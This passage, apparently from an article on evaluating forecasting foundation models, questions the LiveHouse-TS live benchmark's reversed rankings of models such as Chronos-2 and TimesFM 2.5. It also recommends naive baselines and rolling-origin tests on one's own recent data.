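Live scoring does not protect against mistakes in the evaluation itself. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 datasets from 11 fields and reports results for the ten with reliable data. It concludes that live testing reverses the usual ranking. By CRPS, it ranks Moirai 2.0 and Toto best and puts Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, which lead the fixed benchmarks, at the bottom of the foundation models. But in the paper's weekly CRPS rankings, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 each place first in some weeks.

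TimesFM 2.5 also has the best average rank for its point forecasts (3.30) but nearly the worst of the twelve methods for CRPS (9.20). In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study, its WQL was within 6 percent of Moirai 2.0's in every group where rounding allows a comparison. When a model gives only a single number, LiveHouse-TS scores it as if the model had assigned that number 100 percent probability. If the software mistakenly treated TimesFM and Chronos-2 this way in the overall ranking, that would explain both results. Until Wen and colleagues explain the contradiction, their reversed ranking is weak evidence against the fixed benchmarks.

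### Hyndman's advice on baselines and one's own data

In their textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos use the naive and seasonal naive forecasts as benchmarks and consider a new method not worth using if it cannot beat such simple alternatives. To choose between methods, they recommend forecasting the series in question from a rolling origin and comparing the errors. This advice predates foundation models but applies to them directly.

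For someone with a forecasting problem, a test on their own recent data is often better than any public benchmark. Unpublished company records are unlikely to be in a pretraining corpus, and using only the months since a model's release also excludes indirect leakage. The data come from the field where the forecasts will be used, so a model's familiarity with that field improves its score only as much as it would help in practice. A Danish grid operator who tried Theta alongside the pretrained models might have found that the older method was at least as good.

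Such a trial takes little computing time. On the same hardware, Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured a median time per series of 0.02 seconds for Chronos-2, 0.04 for Theta and 3.8 for automatic ARIMA.
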